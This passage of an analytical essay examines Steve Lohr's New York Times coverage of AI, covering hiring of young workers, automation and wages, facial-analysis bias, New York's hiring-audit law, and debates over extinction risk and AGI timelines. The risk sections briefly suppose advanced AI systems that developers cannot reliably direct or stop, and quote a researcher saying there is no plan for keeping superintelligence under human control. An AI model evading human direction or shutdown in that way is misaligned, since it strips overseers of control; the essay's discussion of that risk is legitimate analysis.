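An Apple engineer who missed writing code by hand would speak only anonymously, and Willison suspects that other critics inside companies are keeping quiet. The larger problem for both Thompson and Lohr is that interviews with working developers leave out the people companies decided not to hire. Lohr partly covered this group by reporting weak demand for engineers with three years' experience or less, although labor analysts told him it was too early to say how much of this was due to AI. John Giorgi, a computer scientist at a health care start-up, told him that he now gave his AI assistant some tasks he might otherwise have given an intern. "I would be worried if I were a junior developer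 entering the field now," Giorgi said.

### Automation and inequality

Lohr's earlier work on wages shows that he thinks automation can do harm. His January 2022 article, *Economists Pin More Blame on Tech for Rising Inequality*, reported research by Daron Acemoglu, the MIT economist who later appeared in his United Nations article. Acemoglu attributed half or more of the growth in the US wage gap over 40 years to the automation of tasks that people used to do, with men who lacked college degrees among the hardest hit. Lohr wrote that the economy-wide payoff from machines and software had been "stubbornly elusive." The article also covered what Acemoglu calls "so-so technologies," meaning automation that is good enough to replace workers but not to raise productivity much. Because a disappointing technology can still do harm, evidence that AI isn't paying off should not by itself reassure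 workers.

Autor also made his name by studying how technology and trade eroded American workers' incomes. In *How One Tech Skeptic Decided A.I. Might Benefit the Middle Class* (April 2024), Lohr described what looked like "a stunning conversion." Autor had argued in *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* (2024) that AI could let more people do expert work. Older computers followed explicit rules, so they took over routine work in offices and factories, which had provided middle-income jobs for people without four-year degrees. AI learns from examples instead. It could suggest a diagnosis that a less expert health worker had missed, or warn against prescribing two drugs together, so that the worker could do some of what only doctors do now. Autor reasoned that if more people could do valuable work, employers should pay them more.

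Autor called this "not a forecast but an argument," and Lohr included doubters. Laura Tyson, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, considered it only one possible scenario. Acemoglu said of earlier digital technologies that "it hasn't happened." The article balances opposing views more evenly than the radiology article, where Autor is the only labor economist Lohr quotes.

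The best evidence for Autor's view is that AI often helps beginners most. SIEPR describes a study of a large call center in which an AI assistant raised productivity by 15 percent overall and by 30 percent among novice and less-skilled agents. But making novices more productive doesn't guarantee more jobs for them. If the number of calls stays the same, 77 novices with the assistant can do the work that 100 did without it.

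### Young workers in 2026

Customer service is one of the occupations in which young people's employment has fallen. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records from ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, and sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do. From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose about 10 percent in the other three. If employment in both sets of occupations started at 100, it ended at about 89 in the exposed ones and 110 in the rest. The study's headline figure is the 19 percent difference between 110 and 89. It does not mean that a fifth of these young people lost their jobs, because nearly half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations.

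A year earlier the gap was 15 percent. The gap comes mainly from reduced hiring rather than layoffs or resignations, and more experienced workers show no comparable gap. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks rather than assist with them.

AI has probably caused some of this gap, more plausibly since 2024 than before, but no one can yet reliably estimate how much. *Looking for the Ladder*, from the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, attributes it to the sharp rise in interest rates that began in 2022. SIEPR points out that hiring in exposed occupations started to fall before ChatGPT's release, and that once the Stanford researchers controlled for other influences, the decline among beginners was not notable until 2024. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and that it remains when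 they exclude technology firms and computer occupations. They also concede that it shrinks when they account for education and is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys.

Data from France show a similar pattern. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for the Banque de France, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But terminations had fallen too, and total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment at other firms. A company can hire fewer people and keep the same headcount if fewer people leave.

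These studies support Lohr's doubts about mass unemployment. In the ADP data, employment of all ages in the most exposed occupations still grew by about 4 percent, compared with 6 percent overall. But the studies also show that his framing leaves out reduced hiring. He wrote that AI was helping radiologists "rather than take anyone's job," but a company can stop hiring beginners without taking anyone's job. Autor's point about complexity also applies more to some workers than others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is better at replacing knowledge that people can write down and teach, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, than what people learn through experience. That would leave an experienced radiologist better placed than a beginner in an office.

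By 2026, the Times's own coverage reflected more worry about jobs. Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* (2026), an April reprint of a Times report without a byline, describes economists who still saw little disruption but had begun to think it might come soon. Molly Kinder of the Brookings Institution said she no longer needed students or recent graduates for basic research. Erik Brynjolfsson, who had told Lohr in 2016 that AI would need "decades," now said, "I don't think it's going to be decades this time." Others still sounded like Lohr, including Martha Gimbel of Yale's Budget Lab, who complained that people focused too much on what the technology could do and noted that many hospitals kept paper records for decades after they could have digitized them.

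In November Ben Casselman, another Times reporter, wrote that the evidence on AI and jobs was "far from clear." Microsoft had offered voluntary buyouts to about 60,000 employees, but accounting, legal services and finance had mostly added jobs in October. He asked whether companies that cut back on hiring were replacing workers with AI, waiting to see where it would be useful, or saving money to pay for it.

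In *The New York Times Doesn't Understand AI's Role in Suppressing Wages*, written for the technology site Gizmodo, Matt Novak (2026) finds Casselman's article "mostly fine" but complains that it never mentions wages. He argues that employers can use the fear of AI to hold down pay without replacing anyone. Wages had risen 3.1 percent over the previous year while prices rose 3.7 percent, even though unemployment was only 4.1 percent. He also cites a Boston Fed study in which workers who feared losing their jobs to AI were less likely to think they could negotiate a raise.

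None of this proves that AI lowered wages, since prices can rise faster than pay for many reasons. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that companies were adjusting employment rather than base pay. But their method compares occupations more exposed to AI with less exposed ones, so it could miss a fear that made workers in all occupations more timid. Lohr had already written in his 2024 profile of Autor that even if AI helped less experienced workers most, their pay would also depend on "corporate behavior, worker bargaining power and policy incentives."

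## Bias, extinction and the comparison with other Times writers

When Lohr writes about dangers other than lost jobs and unequal pay, he tends to pick harms that somebody has measured. The clearest examples are two articles on algorithmic bias, which occurs when a system's results are systematically worse for some groups than for others.

### Facial analysis and skin color

In *Facial Recognition Is Accurate, if You're a White Guy* (2018), Lohr reported that commercial software correctly identified the gender of white men in photographs 99 percent of the time, but misidentified the gender of up to nearly 35 percent of darker-skinned women. The figures came from *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, computer scientists then at MIT and Microsoft.

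Researchers usually tested such software on collections of photographs in which about 80 percent or more of the people had lighter skin. Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist settled each person's place on a six-point scale of skin types, and the researchers counted the three darkest types as "darker." In the spring of 2017 they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, which labeled each face male or female. The products made these errors:

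| Product | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

IBM's product mislabeled about 94 of some 270 darker-skinned women, or 35 percent, and roughly one of 385 lighter-skinned men. A coin toss would be wrong 50 percent of the time, so 35 percent is a very poor result. A customer who saw only IBM's overall accuracy of 88 percent would not have known how badly the product did on darker-skinned women.

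Bad photographs could have caused some of this, since the European portraits tended to be sharper. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at the South African portraits, which were of good quality and included people of many skin types. In that group, Microsoft's product got 23.8 percent of the darker-skinned women wrong and made no other mistakes, so photo quality can't be the main explanation.

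Lohr's own explanation was that AI software "is only as smart as the data used to train it." That is plausible, but the study couldn't test it because the companies hadn't disclosed their training data. The headline is also broader than the study. Facial recognition usually means identifying someone, and these products only guessed gender. Lohr describes the task correctly at the start, then moves on to the 117 million American adults in police face-recognition networks, who face a different kind of error. His broader point about bias was still sound, because later tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory, found bias in identification too. Some of the 189 algorithms tested were up to 100 times better at identifying white faces, according to Scientific American's *How NIST Tested Facial Recognition Algorithms for Racial Bias*.

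### New York's hiring law

In May 2023, when governments were discussing sweeping plans for AI, Lohr wrote about a New York City ordinance. *A Hiring Law Blazes a Path for A.I. Regulation* called the city "a modest pioneer." The ordinance, Local Law 144, requires employers that use certain software in hiring or promotion to tell candidates about it, have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, and publish a summary of the results.

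The auditor compares how often the software advances people of each sex and race. Suppose it advances 500 of 1,000 men and 450 of 1,000 women. Dividing the lower rate, 45 percent, by the higher, 50 percent, gives an "impact ratio" of 0.90. Federal regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of unfair impact, but the city sets no minimum ratio. Axios' *NYC law promises to regulate AI in hiring, but leaves crucial gaps* (2023) quoted a city spokesperson as saying the law "does not require any specific actions" after an audit. Ordinary discrimination law still applies.

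Missing information can also make a tool look fairer than it is. If another 500 women left the question about sex blank and the software advanced only 120 of them, the true rate for women would be 38 percent and the ratio 0.76. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) concluded that accounting for such gaps could bring the ratios for many of the tools below 0.8.

They spent hundreds of hours looking for published audits and found 116 by November 2024. Only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies had one, while an industry report found that more than 98 percent used applicant-tracking software, which often includes automated screening. The rest didn't necessarily break the law, which covers software only if it is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrides a conclusion reached another way. Consumer Reports' *New Research*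 points out that companies essentially decide for themselves whether they meet this definition. An employer whose audit results look bad has an incentive to decide that it doesn't, so the published audits probably make the tools look better than they are.

Enforcement was also weak. In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public agencies, called it "ineffective," according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring software, 75 percent of the calls never reached the responsible department. That department had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 in the same set. The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommended changes.

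Lohr's sources expected much of this. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, warned him of loopholes but thought the law "much better than not having a law." Fortune (2023) reported that Alexandra Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy & Technology, told the Times she feared the law would become the national template. Her worry looks better founded now, since job applicants have gained very little protection. Stoyanovich also told Lohr that "until you try to regulate, you won't learn how," and other legislatures can at least see from this law what to avoid.

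In his own voice, Lohr wrote that AI was "advancing at a torrid pace with unknown consequences." This is quite different from his 2016 line about short steps. He seems to have accepted that the technology was moving fast, though he still expected businesses to change slowly.

### What Lohr has said about extinction

Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Lohr's clearest statement about it comes from a speech he gave at a Connecticut library in November 2015, published as *Civility in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Elon Musk had compared developing AI to "summoning the demon." Lohr thought people were getting "seriously ahead of ourselves with Terminator-style scenarios." He expected robot armies and the "singularity," the point at which computers surpass human intelligence and act independently, to come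 "much later, if ever."

His evidence was a Pentagon robotics contest held that June. Two dozen teams sent robots through a mock disaster site to climb steps, turn a valve and use a drill, tasks that would take a person ten minutes at most. The winner needed 45 minutes, and many robots struggled with doorknobs.

The robots' clumsiness was a poor test of the fear Lohr was dismissing. It showed that machines were bad at moving around, but people who worry about losing control of AI mostly worry about software that can plan, persuade and break into computers. Lohr himself told the audience that the AI already around them was "mostly software."

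He also argued that societies reach an "accommodation" with powerful technologies. When Kodak's handheld cameras came out, people complained about "camera fiends" taking their pictures on beaches, and eventually expectations of privacy in public changed. Accommodation depends on people living through the early harm and then adjusting, so the idea is sensible for cameras, hiring software and most of what Lohr covers, but it doesn't help with a mistake that kills everyone.

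Web searches pairing Lohr's name with "extinction," "superintelligence," "doomsday" and "singularity" turn up only this speech. These were not searches of the Times's archive, so they could easily have missed a paragraph on extinction in an article on another subject. His 2025 article on the United Nations meeting, which had AI's dangers in its title, is an obvious one to check. One can conclude only that extinction has not been a prominent theme of his.

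Other Times writers covered extinction risk. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, reported on a one-sentence statement, signed by more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers, that ranked the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. Two years later the columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the forecast "AI 2027", about the possibility that "some kind of machine god" would arrive by 2027. Lohr's silence on the subject may therefore not reflect his beliefs, and his 2015 remarks predate ChatGPT by seven years.

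### Why slow adoption doesn't settle the question

Lohr's business reporting is about how quickly AI changes the economy, which is a different question from whether people could lose control of it. That risk depends on what the most capable systems can do and whether their developers can reliably direct and stop them. If companies need years to get any value from AI, a reader could conclude that it is unlikely to threaten humanity soon, but one laboratory could build a dangerous system while most hospitals were still struggling with their records software.

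Slow adoption could still offer some protection. Developers need money from customers and investors, so a long wait for profits could slow their research. People might also lose control gradually, by handing one decision after another to software, and cautious managers would help prevent that. Neither effect would help much against a system that is dangerous before it goes on sale.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, presents a view close to the one Lohr's articles imply. They put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, which are also Lohr's favorite precedents. They object to both utopian and dystopian forecasts for treating AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. On this point they really do disagree with the people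 who fear extinction. Lohr's evidence about corporate pilot projects can't settle that disagreement, because a company's failure to profit from a chatbot is almost no evidence of how autonomous a later system will be.

Safety researchers have had to answer a similar argument about timing. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, David Sacks, then the Trump administration's AI czar, said "the Doomer narratives were wrong." *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, from the newsletter Obsolete, draws on interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety and governance. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell said their case "isn't about imminence." Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said experts once thought AGI (AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks) was many decades away, but most now expect it within about 20 years. She thought many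 people should be working on the problem now even if AGI were 30 years away.

Russell is right that the argument for danger doesn't need a date, but the argument for urgency does, and some people on Russell's side give one. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10 percent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Hubinger added that the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. That September, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, wrote that the industry understood the risks and was going ahead anyway, according to PBS News' *AI researcher warns companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026).

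Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 10 to 20 percent. His failed forecast about radiologists counts only a little against this estimate, since his mistake was mainly about the labor market. The larger weakness is that all these percentages are personal judgments. Buolamwini and Gebru could measure bias by counting mislabeled faces, but nobody has comparable data for extinction. The lack of data is a good reason for a reporter to handle the figures carefully, but it doesn't mean the risk is small.

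### Is the fear of runaway AI another kind of hype?

Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, thinks warnings of extinction distract from AI's present harms, and so does Gebru, whose study was the basis of Lohr's story on bias. When the extinction statement came out, Bender tweeted that "AI bros" were shouting "Look a monster!" to distract people from data theft, energy use and bias. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023) quoted the tweet and noted a common suspicion that executives exaggerate the threat to seem powerful and responsible. An essay in Noema made the milder point that attention to a rogue superintelligence could draw regulators and researchers away from surveillance, disinformation and military misuse.

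Companies benefit from seeming powerful, but that can't fully explain the warnings about AI. Russell is an academic, and Coxon had left the companies he criticized. Hubinger's remark came weeks before a stock offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and Axios found people calling the remark either a public-relations disaster or deliberate "fear marketing". If an admission that the company has no plan can count as marketing, almost any warning could.

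The worry about distraction is easier to test, and New York's hiring law is one small case. The city passed it in 2021, well before the extinction statement. Its troubles came from a narrow definition, missing data and misdirected phone calls, and there is no sign that fear of superintelligence caused any of them. Elsewhere, efforts against bias and extinction risk may well compete for money and lawmakers' time.

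In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) also objects to the term "artificial intelligence", arguing that it lumps together unrelated things, such as chess programs, protein models and chatbots, and that it was a marketing term from the start. Lohr told his library audience much the same in 2015, when he called John McCarthy's coinage of the phrase "a brainy marketing pitch." But he added that it was also a vision toward which engineers were making real progress, and on that he and Bender disagree.

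Her objection is useful against loose claims about what "AI" will do, but less so against claims about a particular system's abilities. After the mathematical results of 2026, those abilities are much harder to dismiss as salesmanship.

### Roose, Metz and Klein

Other Times writers have taken the prospect of near-term AGI more seriously. In March 2025 Kevin Roose, then the paper's technology columnist, wrote that "what's happening in AI right now is bigger than most people understand." He thought journalists and institutions were underestimating AGI and should prepare for it. That month the columnist Ezra Klein said that "person after person" from AI laboratories and government had told him AGI was about to arrive, probably within two to three years. CJR's *Q&A* (2025), an interview with the technology critic Max Read, describes both pieces.

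Cade Metz, like Lohr, is a reporter, and he has covered both Hinton's warnings and other researchers' doubts that AGI is near. In *Is Ethical A.I. Even Possible?*, Metz (2019) wrote about the ethics principles and review boards that companies were setting up in response to criticism. He warned in his own voice that "idealism can bow to financial pressure." So a Times news reporter can be quite blunt about companies' motives.

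| Writer | Role | Subject | Main sources | Time horizon | Harm put first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lohr, 2018–2025 | Reporter | AI in firms, at work and in hiring | Economists, managers, academics | The present, with change over years | Unfair decisions and unequal pay |
| Metz, 2019 | Reporter | Companies' ethics promises | Companies and their critics | The present | Biased, deceptive or malicious uses |
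| Roose, 2023 and 2025 | Columnist | Extinction warning, then AGI | AI executives and researchers | AGI soon | Extinction, then being unprepared |
| Klein, 2025 and 2026 | Columnist | AGI, then jobs | AI and government insiders, then economists | AGI by about 2028 | Loss of human connection |

The table includes only one or two pieces by each colleague, so it compares articles better than it compares writers. The writers' roles also explain some of the contrast. In his 2023 news report, Roose attributed the warning to "a group of industry leaders" and wrote that the technology "might one day" pose the danger. In his 2025 column, he wrote in the first person, using the phrase "I've come to believe."

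Their choice of sources probably matters more. People at AI laboratories see what the newest systems can do, and their reputations, and often their shares, depend on those systems. The managers Lohr talks to see what happens when an ordinary company tries to use last year's product. A writer who relies mostly on one group will tend to adopt its view of how quickly AI will change things.

Klein's pieces show this well because he used both kinds of source. In spring 2026, a year after warning that AGI was close, he argued that mass unemployment was probably not imminent. He drew on the economist Alex Imas, who expects people to spend more on human contact as machines make knowledge cheap, and noted that the number of accountants quadrupled in the 40 years after the first electronic spreadsheet. But a spreadsheet, like a calculator, does only part of an accountant's job.

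Klein can consistently expect very capable machines soon and doubt that they will eliminate office jobs. For the same reason, Lohr's evidence about jobs doesn't refute Roose. Klein's greatest fear is that young people are losing the ability to form close relationships just as it becomes more valuable. They spent about 12 hours a week with friends in 2003 and about five in 2024. AI companions could make this problem worse, and it has no obvious place in Lohr's categories of costs, wages and tasks.

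Read thinks that columns like Roose's and Klein's from March 2025 made the Times "a huge driver of this most recent AI hype cycle." He mainly objects that AGI has no agreed, measurable definition, so readers can't tell what the writers are predicting, and that journalists help companies raise money by using the industry's term. At the time, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft even let OpenAI end the partnership once its board declared that the company had achieved AGI. Read wanted writers to drop the term without pretending that AI was weak or unprofitable.

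When CJR's interviewer suggested that underestimating AI would be a serious mistake, Read answered that he didn't think journalists had been underestimating it. As of December 2026, that answer looks doubtful. AI has advanced so quickly since then that Roose seems right that most people don't understand it. Klein's two to three years will end by March 2028 at the latest. But Read's complaint about definitions still holds, because without an agreed test people could argue indefinitely about whether Klein's sources were right.

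Read's criticism doesn't fit Lohr very well. Read distinguished journalists who doubt that AI works from those who find it impressive but doubt that anyone will make money from it. Lohr resembles a patient version of the second kind. He seldom needs the word AGI because he can ask whether a particular bank or hospital got what it paid for. That makes his articles easier to check than Roose's or Klein's columns, but leaves him with less to tell readers about systems that customers haven't bought yet.
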